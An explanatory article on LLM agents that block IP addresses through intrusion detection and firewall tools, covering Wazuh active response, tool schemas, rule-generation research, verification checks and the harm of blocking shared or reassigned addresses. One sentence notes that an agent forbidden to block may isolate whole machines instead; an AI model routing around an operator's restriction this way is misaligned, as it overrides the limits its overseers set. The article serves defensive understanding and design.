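# LLM agents that act on security infrastructure, such as blocking IP addresses through an intrusion detection system

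## How does an agent that acts on security tools differ from an assistant that answers questions?

Large language models were first used in computer security mostly as advisers. An analyst would paste in a log and ask what it meant. Researchers and companies have since connected the same models to network security software, so a model can read the log itself and then act, for example by adding a firewall rule, isolating a machine from others on the network or resetting a password. Steps like these, which aim to stop an attack from spreading, are called containment. The system that takes them is an LLM agent, a language model that runs in a loop, reading information, calling software tools and using the results to continue until the task is done.

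Much of the interest in these agents comes from a shortage of security staff. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) cites estimates of 1.8 to 4 million unfilled security jobs worldwide and describes analysts who struggle to pick out real attacks among large numbers of alarms. A survey, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), found that intrusion detection and response now ties with finding software flaws as the largest area of research on security agents.

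### The machinery of a defended network

An IP address is a numerical label, such as 203.0.113.45, that identifies a device on a network so that other machines can send it traffic. A firewall is a gateway that limits access between networks in line with local security policy, according to a definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. A single computer can also run a firewall to filter its own traffic. Blocking an address usually means adding a firewall rule that discards all traffic from it.

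An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that watches a host (a single machine) or a network for signs of attack and raises alerts. A network-based IDS analyses the traffic passing some point, often the boundary with the internet. A host-based IDS examines one machine's logs, running programs and file changes. An intrusion prevention system does the same work as an IDS and also tries to stop what it finds. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, a NIST bulletin (Radack, 2007), sets out these distinctions and adds that many incidents are not malicious. For example, someone may mistype an address and try to connect to the wrong system. An alert can therefore be accurate about what happened even though the person involved is harmless. A false positive occurs when a system treats a harmless address, machine or user as hostile.

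The people who handle the alerts work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems and respond to attacks. A SOC relies on telemetry, which is the logs, metrics and traces that systems record about their own activity. *To SOC or not to SOC?*, which David S wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a central tool that collects the logs, checks them against rules and produces alerts for analysts to sort. According to Habibzadeh and colleagues, junior analysts usually do the first sorting and pass the worrying cases to more experienced analysts.

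### Blocking without a language model

Automatic blocking is much older than LLM agents. Radack wrote in 2007 that products usually let administrators turn prevention on or off for each type of alert and choose what form it takes.

Wazuh, an open-source monitoring platform that includes a host-based IDS, calls its version active response: the system runs a command, such as adding a firewall rule, when an alert fires or an operator asks. A small program on each protected machine forwards events to a central manager, which compares them with its rules. (Wazuh calls this small program an "agent". It contains no language model, and "host program" will do for it here.)

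Wazuh's *Blocking SSH brute-force attack with Active Response* describes the standard case. SSH is the usual way to log in to a Linux server remotely, and a brute-force attack on it consists of guessing passwords. In the example, an attacking machine runs a tool that tries ten random passwords from a file. The failed logins match rule 5763 on the Wazuh manager, which sends a firewall-drop command to the attacked server. The host program on that server then runs a script that adds the attacker's address to iptables, the Linux firewall. The server discards all traffic from that address for 180 seconds, and none of the twelve test packets the attacker sends gets an answer. A timeout then lifts the block. The host program also logs the event, which produces a second alert so that analysts can see that a block took place.

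An administrator chose the triggering rule, the command, the machine that runs it and the 180 seconds beforehand. Wazuh's *Additional information* covers two refinements, longer blocks for repeat offenders and a list of addresses that active response must never block. An older page, Wazuh's *Active response*, shows a rule that fires only if a web attack comes from an address on a public list of known bad sources. Even then, the software is only looking things up. Whoever wrote the rule made the judgement, perhaps months earlier, and may have made it badly. Wazuh's *Active Response* warns that poor rules and responses can leave a machine more vulnerable than before.

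### What the model adds

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) write in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* that an automated defender must choose an action and its target at each step. A Wazuh configuration fixes the action in advance and takes the target from the alert, whereas a language model can choose both as it responds, using free text and evidence that comes in several forms.

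*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) gives an example in which a model receives a prose description of a network (two subnetworks joined by a switch, every server on Windows XP) and alerts showing that a server is contacting an attacker's control machine. As part of its response, the model uses the address in the alerts and the network layout in the description to write a rule for the main switch or firewall that blocks outbound traffic to that machine. The model also predicts which alerts would follow a series of actions, so it can test a plan before anyone carries it out.

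Because a language model works from a description, it can read a new one when the network changes instead of being retrained. Earlier learning systems for the same job used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Nyberg and colleagues found that those tested on real or virtual networks assumed a fixed layout; many would need retraining whenever the network changed. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* reports that one defender built purely on a language model matched the strongest reinforcement-learning entry in CAGE-2, a simulated network-defence challenge, without retraining.

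*CAI Fluency* (2025) distinguishes automation, which executes predefined tasks, from autonomy, which adapts to situations that nobody programmed. By these definitions, the Wazuh password rule is automation even though no person approves the block, while a model that works out its own target shows some autonomy even if a person must approve every step.

The model adds no new way to stop traffic, since its block runs through the same firewall as the old rule did. It can use only the telemetry that somebody already collects. It is also slow by machine standards. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for SOC agents, a fairly small language model took a median of 3.78 seconds to write up an incident, which was 60 percent of the whole response time.

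Having more actions to choose from does not guarantee a better choice. Nyberg and colleagues put a virtual network of 37 machines under automated attack for two hours and had different defenders operate Wazuh's active response. Each defender could power a machine off or cut it off from the other subnetworks. A hand-written policy that acted on every alert stopped the attacker but took many machines out of service. One policy trained by reinforcement learning consistently did better. Five people with experience of log analysis did best overall, and they handled false positives better than any of the software. The study did not test a language model, but it shows how much the results depend on which action and target a defender chooses, even when all defenders have the same two commands.

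### One request, two systems

A user types: "Someone is guessing passwords on our web server. Block them." The server's log shows a run of failed logins from 203.0.113.45. (The address belongs to nobody. Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda (2010), in *IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation*, list its range among those kept for examples.)

An assistant answers in text. It might explain how to find the source of the failed logins, give the firewall command with a placeholder for the IP address, and suggest turning off password logins. Even if the answer is excellent, the password guessing continues until someone runs the command.

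An agent goes through a loop:

1. **Request.** The software around the model passes it the user's sentence, the operator's standing instructions and a list of tools with descriptions. Say there are two: one searches the logs, the other blocks an address.
2. **Reading.** The model asks for a search of recent failed logins on the web server. The software runs the search and hands back the entries, with 203.0.113.45 among them.
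3. **Tool call.** The model produces a structured request that names the blocking function and gives the address as its argument.
4. **Execution.** The software carries the request out, here by passing it to Wazuh, and the server's firewall begins to drop the traffic.
5. **Result.** A confirmation or an error message goes back to the model, which either calls another tool (to check that the failed logins have stopped, perhaps) or reports to the user that it has finished.

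The model only writes text. OpenAI tells developers that the model produces the tool call and their own application has to execute it. Anthropic describes the same cycle for its Claude models, and notes that developers can intercept, change or refuse a call before it runs. After a refusal, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. On a security network, if an operator forbids blocking but leaves the model a tool for isolating whole machines, the model may isolate a machine instead.

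For a network, the important difference is between tools that only read and tools that change something. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agent loops, is slightly too simple in saying that a language model can answer questions while an agent can do things, because a model can have tools and still only advise. In a demonstration by Cisco Talos, a security research group, a model looks up a web domain in a live threat database and replies with a verdict such as "do not connect". The model runs through a full loop with a real tool, but nothing stops anyone from connecting. Talos points out that a security gateway would have enforced the restriction.

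### What follows when software executes

An agent carries out actions itself, possibly at night with nobody watching, while an assistant leaves them to a person. The other differences follow from this one.

Suppose the model swaps two digits in the address and writes 203.0.113.54. An assistant's user may catch the error by comparing the command with the log, but an agent's tool call creates a live firewall rule that blocks a stranger while the guessing continues. The assistant's user may still miss the error, though. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) points out that someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it.

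An agent and an assistant also differ in whose permissions they rely on. People can act on an assistant's advice only with their own access, so a receptionist who learns the right firewall command still cannot run it on the company's server. An agent acts with credentials that somebody gave it. *Wazuh MCP Server*, a third-party program by gensecaihq that connects language models to Wazuh, keeps a Wazuh user name and password in its settings. Its 14 active-response tools require a separate write permission, so a read-only token can query but cannot trigger an action. This is an example of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Without some such division, anyone who can type to the agent can act with its permissions.

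A reader can ignore a bad answer, but a bad action may have to be undone, and how fully it can be reversed depends on what it was. Wazuh has stateful responses, which revert after a set time, and stateless ones, which happen once and have no built-in way to be undone. The 180-second block is stateful, while deleting a file is stateless. Even when a block expires on schedule, the traffic it stopped is still lost. An agent with a broad set of tools may have to choose between reversible and irreversible steps within a single task.

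A wrong answer also misleads one reader, whereas a wrong rule can affect people who never took part in the conversation. The number of systems and users a mistaken action affects, called its blast radius, depends partly on where the command runs. Wazuh's *How it works* lists the options: the machine that raised the alert, the manager, one other named machine, or every machine at once. A mistaken block keeps someone off a website if it applies only to the web server, but shuts them out of every service the company runs if it applies to every machine.

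Responsibility is also harder to assign when an agent acts. A person who follows an assistant's advice runs the command themselves, but if an agent blocks a customer, the user who typed "Block them", the team that gave the agent its credentials and the firm that sold it can all blame one another. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* holds that accountability for outcomes should stay with the human defender. Applying that principle requires naming who is responsible. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks, recommends that approvals and audit records identify the operator on call, who has authority over each affected area, and who is responsible after an incident. It adds that accountability collapses if anyone can tamper with the logs.

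### Four degrees of autonomy

Several published scales rank agents by how independently they act. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) defines six levels, modeled on those for driving automation, that range from no tools to full autonomy, and it places most real systems as of mid-2025 in the middle. A coarser division is enough for an agent that can change a firewall, because the relevant differences are when a rule takes effect and whether a person saw it first.

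Some agents only detect attacks, reading telemetry and reporting what appears to be happening. Cognitive SOC, described in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, turns raw alerts into a written account and links its claims to sources. On a test set of 1,000 alerts, it linked 99.6 percent of the evidence to a source. In the password case, such an agent would report an attack from 203.0.113.45 and leave any response to the SOC.

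Other systems recommend actions rather than taking them. *RAVEN* (2026) writes a report on an alert and, once an analyst has approved the report, drafts a firewall rule. It picks the device at the network's edge from a written description of the infrastructure. If it finds no such device, it reports this and falls back on a generic rule. The analyst's approval covers only the diagnosis, so somebody still has to judge the rule.

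An agent that acts after approval prepares the tool call and waits for a person to approve it. The person only has to press a button, whereas with an agent that only recommends a change, they have to carry it out themselves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) calls this person an approver and raises the question of how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping". It also notes that if the agent should ask only before consequential actions, there must be a reliable way to identify them.

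Finally, some agents act alone. The defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which ran on test networks, had administrator credentials, documentation of the network's layout and access to Wazuh's programming interface. When it detected failed logins or port scans (probes for open services), a language model chose the response: add a firewall rule, kill a process, change credentials, isolate a machine or set up a decoy. Because a model chose the response, the defence varied from run to run.

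One agent can have different degrees of autonomy for different actions. *SENTINEL-RL* allows reversible containment after a second agent checks the evidence, which takes 0.07 seconds, but requires a person to approve irreversible changes. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends human approval for high-impact or state-changing actions, and autonomy only for actions that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. A 180-second block is hard to classify under this recommendation because it changes the firewall's state but also reverses automatically.

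The password request is also hard to classify. "Block them" is approval in a sense, because the user has asked for a block. But the user named no address and may never have opened the log. An agent that acts immediately has permission to block, but it decides on its own which address to block, where and for how long.

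## How does a plain-language request become a blocking rule?

A firewall rule needs an address, the direction of the traffic and often a port, the number that identifies which service on a computer should receive a packet. A request such as "Someone is guessing passwords on our web server. Block them." provides none of these in a form the firewall can use.

### What the tool asks for

Each tool description that the model receives consists of a name, a line or two of prose, and a schema, which lists the arguments and the kind of value each one takes. A blocking tool for the web server might look like this, slightly simplified:

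```
name:         block_ip
description:  Block an IP address at a machine's firewall
arguments:
  address     text, required
  direction   "in" or "out"; "in" if absent
  port        number; all ports if absent
  host        text, required
  duration    number of seconds; permanent if absent
```

Once a search of the log has turned up 203.0.113.45, the model fills in the arguments:

```
block_ip(address="203.0.113.45", direction="in", port=22,
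         host="web-01", duration=3600)
```

The surrounding software then runs a command on web-01 that adds one line to the Linux firewall:

```
iptables -I INPUT -p tcp -s 203.0.113.45 --dport 22 -j DROP
```

"INPUT" is the list of rules for arriving traffic, "-s" gives the source address, "--dport 22" restricts the rule to the usual SSH port, and "DROP" discards the packet without a reply. The command doesn't name the host because it runs on that machine. It also doesn't include the one-hour limit. An iptables rule stays until something removes it, so the software has to delete the rule after 3,600 seconds.

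Real tools often have less detailed descriptions. Many of them use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common interface through which a program can offer tools to any compatible model. *OPNSense MCP Server* is one such program for OPNsense, an open-source firewall. According to PolicyLayer's *ids_block_ip*, a vendor's page about the server's blocking tool, the definition reads "Block an IP address detected by IDS". It doesn't specify whether the block is permanent or which traffic it covers, so a model has to guess. The server's instructions advise new users to start in read-only mode.

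Glama's directory of MCP servers lists another tool, *wazuh_run_active_response*, which takes the number of a machine, such as 001, and a Wazuh command, such as firewall-drop. It also lists a third, *block_ip*, which requires an IP address and accepts an optional duration. But the code for *block_ip* only returns a message telling the user to manage blocks on a website, so the call succeeds without blocking the address.

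Even a correct call can have different effects on different machines. Wazuh's *Default active response scripts* describes a block-ip program, new in version 5, that tries several methods in order until it finds one available. On Linux, it tries two kinds of firewall before falling back on the file /etc/hosts.deny. Only some services check that file, so a machine that relies on it may still accept other traffic from the attacker.

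### What the sentence left open

Each argument has wrong values that a firewall will accept without complaint.

| Argument | What the user gave | A sensible value | A wrong value that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | "them" | 203.0.113.45 | 203.0.113.0/24 (256 addresses) or 203.0.0.0/16 (65,536) |
| Direction | nothing | traffic from the attacker | traffic to the attacker |
| Port | "guessing passwords" | the port that the login service uses | 22, if the service has moved |
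| Host | "our web server" | one machine | every machine |
| Duration | nothing | an hour | for ever |

The notation /24 means that the first 24 of an address's 32 bits are fixed and the rest can vary, so a block on a /n range covers 2^(32−n) addresses. An attacker who rents several machines from one hosting company may have neighbouring addresses, which can be a good reason to widen a block, but not when the log shows only one source. If the tool accepts any text as an address and the model mistakenly writes 203.0.113.45/24, iptables ignores the final 45 and blocks all 256 addresses in the range.

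People also refer to addresses indirectly. In a sample conversation on Glama, a model lists three alerts and the user replies, "Block that source IP on agent-003". Only one alert concerns that machine, so the model correctly picks 10.0.1.45. But addresses that begin with 10 are private, so the attack came from inside the organisation's network. A rule on agent-003 alone leaves 10.0.1.45 free to attack the other servers. The model did what the user asked, but the user probably needed something else. A server listed on Glama advertises a much broader one-sentence request, "Block all traffic from Russia", and its developers advise people to use the server only in a lab.

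The direction of traffic is easy to lose because people rarely mention it. In *PACE*, Samdaliri and Yao had ChatGPT-5 write 1,000 firewall rules as structured records. Their printed sample drops traffic for 203.0.113.45 on port 22, and its stated purpose is to block SSH from a suspicious host. The record has a field for the target's address but none for direction. In their diagram, a record of the same form becomes a rule that matches a packet's destination. Converted this way, the sample would stop the server from connecting to the suspicious host but still let that host connect to the server.

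A model may know which port a service normally uses but not which port it uses on a particular network. In *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026), one of the security specialists who reviewed a model's detection rules objected that "JumpServer runs on port 2222 and not 22". Blocking port 22 would not protect a machine like that. Wazuh's firewall-drop avoids the problem by dropping traffic from an address on every port, but an innocent visitor who shares the address then loses access to the website too.

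The phrase "our web server" may refer to one machine or several. To carry out a sample request on Glama, "Block IP 203.0.113.55 on all web servers", the model must find out which machines are web servers. Wazuh's documentation marks the option to run a command on every machine "Use with caution". But a command on a single machine can also ban an address from the entire network, as in Wazuh's example of a machine that runs the software for a company's edge firewall. Wazuh's manual *Incident response (IR)* describes a product that proposes and carries out blocks, which always apply only to the affected machine.

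A block requested through a model may not expire on its own. The 180-second block in Wazuh's tutorial ended automatically because one of Wazuh's own detection rules had triggered it. A model's tool call normally arrives through Wazuh's API, and gensecaihq warns that Wazuh ignores the timeout on commands sent this way. Its tool therefore rejects any call that specifies a duration, and the blocks it creates stay until someone removes them. This is better than silently ignoring the duration, which would turn a request to block an address "for an hour" into a permanent rule. However, Wazuh says that its incident-response product, which uses the same API, creates blocks with the standard timeout. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so an operator should test whether blocks expire before relying on either.

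### A form for the model, ordinary code for the firewall

One way to limit these mistakes is to keep the model from writing firewall commands. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (Taghiyev and Aslanbayli, 2025) presents a prototype in which the model only fills in a structured record and ordinary code does the rest. The record, called an intermediate representation, sits between the user's words and the firewall's language. It is typed, meaning that each field accepts only a specified kind of value.

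The user supplies a request and a file that describes the network. The file lists address objects (names for addresses or ranges), services, and zones (parts of the network that the firewall treats alike). A model acting as the "Resolver Agent" matches the user's phrases to entries in the file, so "our web server" becomes a particular object. A model acting as the "IR Builder Agent" then writes a record whose fields include the action, protocol, source, destination, ports, zones, direction, priority, logging and time window. The software constrains the model's output during generation so that the record always fits the schema.

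A compiler, which is a conventional program with no model in it, translates the record into commands for firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks. For the password request, the output would look roughly like this:

```
set rulebase security rules block-1 from outside
set rulebase security rules block-1 to servers
set rulebase security rules block-1 source 203.0.113.45
set rulebase security rules block-1 destination web_server
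set rulebase security rules block-1 application any
set rulebase security rules block-1 service any
set rulebase security rules block-1 action deny
```

The compiler always produces the same commands from the same record, and it returns an error if a field has no equivalent on the target firewall. Because the compiler produces the commands, the model cannot invent one that does not exist. The compiler never connects to a device, so a person still has to install the result. A reviewer can read the record without knowing Palo Alto's syntax and compare it with the user's original sentence, which is stored in the record.

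The design suits standing policies better than emergency blocks. For a request such as "let HR reach the payroll service", the file already names both HR and the payroll service. It has no name for an attacker, so the address has to enter the record as a number or a range, which can't be compared with anything in the file.

Vercel, a web-hosting company, sells a similar service. Its *Generate a firewall rule from natural language* documents a web address where developers send a description in ordinary words and get back a structured rule with a name, an on/off flag, a group of conditions and an action.

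### Four checks, one of which can stop a rule

Taghiyev and Aslanbayli put four checks around the record and the commands.

A linter is a program that searches for suspicious constructions without running anything. The general linter detects structural faults such as empty source or destination lists, duplicate rule names, impossible port ranges and unsupported actions. A second linter checks Palo Alto's particular requirements, such as which characters a schedule's name may contain. It also warns about odd combinations, such as the same object being both source and destination. Both linters only issue warnings, so the system still generates the commands when they find a fault.

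The Safety Gate stops the process by rejecting any rule that allows traffic from any source to any destination, or that lacks a source, destination, zone or protocol.

After the compiler runs, the prototype adds the commands to the configuration of an invented device with a minimal set of interfaces, zones and address objects. It then passes this configuration to Batfish, a tool that analyses network configurations offline. Batfish reports commands it cannot parse, references to undefined objects, and unused definitions. The prototype sends these findings to the operator, but they do not block the rule either.

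These checks mostly guard against allowing too much traffic. A rule that denies traffic from 203.0.0.0/16 has a source, a destination, zones and a protocol, so by the paper's description the gate would pass it. The linter also flags deny rules that have a schedule as unusual, so it would warn about a block limited to certain hours but not a permanent one, even though the permanent block could shut out more traffic.

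Batfish can compute which traffic a configuration allows, but the prototype does not use this ability, which Taghiyev and Aslanbayli leave for future work. The invented device also takes its zones and objects from the same file that the model used. If that file contains the web server's old address, the model and the device will both use it, and Batfish will find no broken references. The invented device contains none of the rules already on the real firewall. Palo Alto firewalls apply the first rule that matches, so a new deny rule placed below an old rule that lets everyone reach the web server never takes effect, and the password guessing continues even though the commands are valid.

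In Help Net Security's *Turning plain language into firewall rules*, Rob Rodriguez of FireMon, which makes firewall-management software, said that large companies' object lists often contain old address groups and definitions that are no longer accurate. Rodriguez suggested requiring a clean-up or explicit confirmation before a model may use a stale object, and also wanted an analysis of which new paths a rule would open. For a blocking rule, a useful analysis would list the current traffic that the rule would cut off.

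### What the 85 percent measures

To test the prototype, Taghiyev and Aslanbayli wrote test cases that each contain a request, the record it should produce, and the commands that should follow. The requests refer to invented networks, such as those of an online shop and a smart factory. One example asks to let a web server reach a database on port 5432 during business hours. The model passes a test only if its record matches the expected record exactly, and the compiler passes only if the text of its commands is identical to the expected text.

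About 85 percent of the tests passed, but the paper does not give the number of tests, so the figure's precision is unclear. Exact matching is strict because it counts harmless differences as failures, but the same people designed the system and wrote the answers. They attribute most failures to subtle ambiguities in the requests and to unusual cases in Palo Alto's syntax.

Outside a test, there is no expected record to compare with. A syntax error is likely to come to light when Batfish or the firewall rejects the command. A misread request produces a record that looks like any other. In the password case, all of the following have the right type and would get through the four checks:

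- 203.0.113.54, with two digits swapped
- a /16 range in place of one address
- the test web server in place of the public one
- a rule with no end date

Catching any of these requires comparing the rule with evidence from outside it, such as the log or the user's answer to a question. The model can record ambiguities it detects, but none of the four checks stops a rule because of them. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli list clarifying questions as a future improvement.

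Commands that follow a request literally can also do something the administrator didn't intend. Samdaliri and Yao give an example in which an administrator wants to block all incoming traffic from outside the company's network, except secure web traffic to the web server. Their three iptables commands let in secure web traffic, let in everything from 192.168.0.0/16, and drop the rest. The administrator never specified that address range. The last command also drops replies from outside machines that the server contacts, for example to download an update, because those replies are incoming traffic too. An experienced Linux firewall administrator would add an exception for replies, but would not think to mention it in the request.

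### Experts review a model's rules

Di Filippo and colleagues studied detection rules, which define what traffic should trigger an IDS alert. A bad detection rule usually wastes analysts' time without blocking anyone. But if alerts trigger automatic blocking, each false alert blocks legitimate traffic.

In one study, researchers gave language models an inventory of a network, a list of its known vulnerabilities and, in some runs, code that exploits them. The models wrote rules for Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system. Software compiled each rule in Snort and returned any error messages so that the model could try again. The researchers tested 27 models in six network scenarios and collected 2,871 candidate rules, of which 1,863 compiled. Models with fewer than about 4 billion parameters produced almost no usable rules, while the best models reached 85 to 87 percent in one scenario.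 The error messages mattered a great deal, because only about 22 percent of the rules from Llama 3.3 70B, the model with the best syntax, were valid at the first attempt.

The exploit code raised the average share of valid rules from 67 to 75 percent, but it also raised the share with invented details from 2.8 to 12.9 percent. The 12.9 percent figure seems to be the source of the abstract's statement that "logic hallucinations" occurred in 12 percent of cases. The count covers only mistakes that software can find, namely IP addresses that appear nowhere in the model's input and references to unrelated vulnerabilities. Invented addresses were more common, which is worrying for an agent that blocks addresses. Some exploit code contains sample addresses, and models may have copied them into the rules.

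For the human part of the study, the team contacted 137 people and used the answers of ten. Two of the ten had more than ten years of experience, and four had only one. The ten participants saw rules from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model that ranked best overall, after the team had filtered out the detectable hallucinations.

The reviewers judged 37.5 percent of the rules fit to deploy, a rough figure because it appears to rest on four rules and forty answers. They objected that one rule looked for attacks on file sharing while its message described SSH password guessing. They said others had the wrong port or direction, or were so general that they would fire on ordinary file transfers. Reviewers rated the effort to fix a rejected rule at 4.25 out of 5, and one said that an engineer would have to research the vulnerability from scratch. The four most experienced reviewers rejected rules in 11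 of 16 answers, a higher rate than the group as a whole.

The same people gave the system 67 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which the paper treats as the threshold for good usability. Their trust in letting it deploy rules automatically averaged 2 out of 5. People can easily assume a rule is correct because it is valid or because the system is easy to use, and the less experienced reviewers had more trouble finding faults as the networks grew.

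All 27 models date from early 2025 or before, and current models are far stronger, so the error rates are probably out of date. Mistakes that come from missing information are likely to last longer, because even a stronger model can't infer that somebody moved a service to port 2222.

Ambiguous wording matters less when the input is a firewall configuration, because the configuration already fixes every address and port. Moving it to another vendor's firewall is difficult because some features have no exact equivalent there. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli give the example of a rule that recognises an application on one platform but can only match a port number on another. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cross-Vendor Firewall Configuration Migration* (Zaman, 2026), published in May by the security-training organisation SANS, compares Claude and ChatGPT on a single representative migration task.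 It can therefore show how a model handles a migration but cannot give a general success rate.

### Checking rules against fixed properties

PACE, which Samdaliri and Yao designed for blocking, checks whether a rule would cut off something important. Its verifier first tests whether the rule is plausible, using the condition d(O, K) ≤ δ. O is the model's proposed rule, K is what the operator has recorded about the system, d measures how far the rule departs from safe configurations, and δ is the largest departure allowed. In the prototype, d is the number of violations the rule commits. The possible violations are disrupting an essential protocol, an essential service or a management address, using a wildcard, and conflicting with an existing block on a malicious range.

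The verifier then tests five properties, which the paper calls invariants:

1. No rule blocks an essential service.
2. No two rules contradict each other.
3. Every packet gets exactly one verdict.
4. Chains of rules that depend on each other come to an end.
5. An earlier, verified state exists to go back to.

If a rule fails, the verifier sends the model a description of the violation and asks for a correction.

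Of the 1,000 rules from ChatGPT-5, 963 passed without correction. Of the other 37, 23 failed the plausibility test and 14 failed because their dependency chains were too long, although the paper names chain length as the main cause. The prototype checks rules but does not enforce them.

A rule can pass verification without targeting the right threat. If someone swapped two digits and blocked a stranger's address, 203.0.113.54, the rule would pass every test because it harms no essential service and contradicts nothing. The verifier can protect only what is on its lists, and a customer's home IP address will not be there. The rule format also has no field for duration, and Samdaliri and Yao acknowledge that time-dependent rules are hard to express in their scheme.

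They also offer a theorem that if two sets of rules each pass, the combination is safe, so a system can add rules without rechecking everything. The theorem assumes that conflicts are transitive, but conflicts between ordinary firewall rules are not. Suppose rules A and C allow an address and rule B drops it. A conflicts with B, and B conflicts with C, but A and C agree. If A belongs to one verified set and B to another, combining the sets creates a conflict even though each set passed. An operator who adds a model's rules one at a time still needs to check the whole list.

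### A model that writes rules for a faster engine

The systems described so far handle one plain-language request at a time. In *Toward LLM-Driven Rule Generation for Enforcement Systems*, Fu and Williams let a model write rules continuously. Their prototype, VibeWAF, is a web application firewall, which filters web requests by their content as well as their address. A conventional rule engine handles every web request that matches a rule. The rest go to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which decides whether each one is an attack and writes a rule to block or allow similar ones later.

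The arrangement exists because asking the model took about 6.5 seconds per request. As the rules accumulated, they eventually covered 88 percent of requests, and the average delay fell below 0.4 seconds.

Fu and Williams first checked that the model could write working rules. They gave it 40 malicious requests and tested whether each rule blocked the request that had prompted it. The success rate was 90.7 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent after the model received the engine's error messages. The test checked only that a rule blocked its own malicious request, so a rule that blocked every visitor to the site would also pass.

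A broader test used 4,824 requests, half of them attacks. VibeWAF caught 92.8 percent of the attacks, while a well-known set of rules maintained by human experts caught 79.3 percent. But 26 percent of the requests VibeWAF blocked were harmless, compared with 8 percent for the experts' rules. These figures imply that VibeWAF blocked about a third of all harmless requests and the experts' rules about 7 percent. The model was also more precise when it judged each request directly than when the engine applied its rules, so some precision was lost in turning its judgements into rules.

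Rules that allow traffic caused a different problem. Fu and Williams ran VibeWAF on eleven kinds of attack and then introduced a twelfth, SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a web request. Detection dropped sharply, although they had expected the model to spot the new attack at once. Allow rules from the earlier traffic matched many of the new requests and let them through without sending them to the model. Detection recovered to about 80 percent only as some variants failed to match the old rules and prompted new ones.

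VibeWAF never deletes rules, and it had written more than 750 after 5,000 requests. Fu and Williams suggest counting how often each rule matches, merging duplicates, and retiring rules that have become obsolete or were too broad from the start.

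## What harm can a wrong block do?

Blocking an attacker's IP address can cut off innocent people, even when the agent has copied the address correctly from the log. More than one person can use the same address, and a firewall that drops traffic from 203.0.113.45 drops it for everyone who uses that address while the rule is in place.

### Many customers behind one address

IPv4, the older form of internet address, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the registries that hand them out had used up their spare ones by the early 2010s. Many internet providers now use carrier-grade NAT (network address translation), which gives many customers the same public address and keeps track of which replies belong to whom. Hundreds or even thousands of clients can appear to come from a single address this way without knowing it, according to *One IP address, many users*, written by Giotsas and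 Fayed for Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for websites. People also share addresses when they use a VPN or proxy service, or work for a company that sends all its staff's traffic through one gateway.

Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, measured how common shared addresses are, using the logs of a large content delivery network (a company that serves web content from machines near the visitor). One household's traffic is irregular, but the combined traffic of many households follows a smooth daily wave. The researchers looked for addresses whose hourly request counts followed such a wave over three weekdays. They estimate that an address that passes this test generally serves at least 50 to 100 subscribers. The 1.6 percent of active IPv4 addresses that passed sent 41 percent of all IPv4 requests. Their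 share of requests rose from 36 percent in January 2024 to 45 percent in October 2025.

The 41 percent figure is more relevant for an agent that picks addresses out of a log. Very few active addresses are heavily shared, but they send so much traffic that a random line of a web server's log often contains one. Attack traffic may have a different mix from ordinary traffic, so 41 percent is only a rough guide. Heavily shared addresses send 29 percent of IPv4 traffic in Europe and 97 percent in Somalia, so the same blocking policy can do much more damage to customers in one place than in another. IPv6, the newer form of address, mostly avoids the problem, since only 5.6 percent of its traffic comes from heavily shared addresses.

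Sharing an address also makes innocent traffic look suspicious. Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's customers rate-limit addresses shared through carrier-grade NAT three times as often as other addresses, even though bots sent a smaller share of the traffic from the shared addresses (7 percent on average, against 13.1 percent for the others). The likely reason is that a rate limit refuses requests above a set number per address, and an address with more people behind it makes more requests.

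The same thing can happen with failed logins. Fail2ban, an open-source program, reads a server's logs and bans addresses. Under a copy of its settings published by YunoHost, a project for people who run their own servers, it bans an address for ten minutes after ten failures within ten minutes. Suppose 1,000 employees of one company log in to a supplier's website through the same gateway within ten minutes, and 2 percent of them mistype their password once. The supplier's server records 20 failures from one address, twice the limit, and Fail2ban blocks the whole company. A language model given the same log would receive a run of failed logins from a single source, much like the one in the password case.

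### Addresses that change hands

Providers also move addresses from one customer to another, so a block can outlast the attacker's use of the address. In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) studied 151 public blocklists, which are lists of addresses linked to spam, attacks or other abuse. They found shared addresses on about 60 percent of the lists, and addresses from ranges where customers get a new address roughly every day on about 53 percent. The lists dropped these daily-changing addresses within three days on average, but by then two or three customers may have held the same one.

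The researchers found up to 78 users behind a single address, and some shared or reassigned addresses stayed listed for 44 days. Both figures are probably too low. The researchers detected sharing by looking for several users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, on the same address at once, so they missed everyone who didn't use it. They also couldn't observe a listing for more than 44 days, because that was the length of their longer observation period. However, they detected only two users behind most of the shared addresses.

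In a survey of 65 network operators, 59 percent used blocklists to block traffic directly. Wazuh's example rule for checking addresses against a public list uses AlienVault's, which was among the three lists with the most shared addresses. An agent that finds an address on such a list learns that someone using it once misbehaved, but the current user may be someone else.

### Forged addresses

An attacker can also forge a packet's source address, but whether this works depends on the protocol. Web and SSH connections normally use TCP, in which the server replies to the claimed source and the sender must answer that reply before the connection opens. Someone who forges an address normally never sees the reply, so the failed logins in the password case almost certainly came through 203.0.113.45, even if its owner knows nothing about them. UDP, which carries most domain name system (DNS) lookups,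 has no such exchange, so a single forged packet looks the same as a real one.

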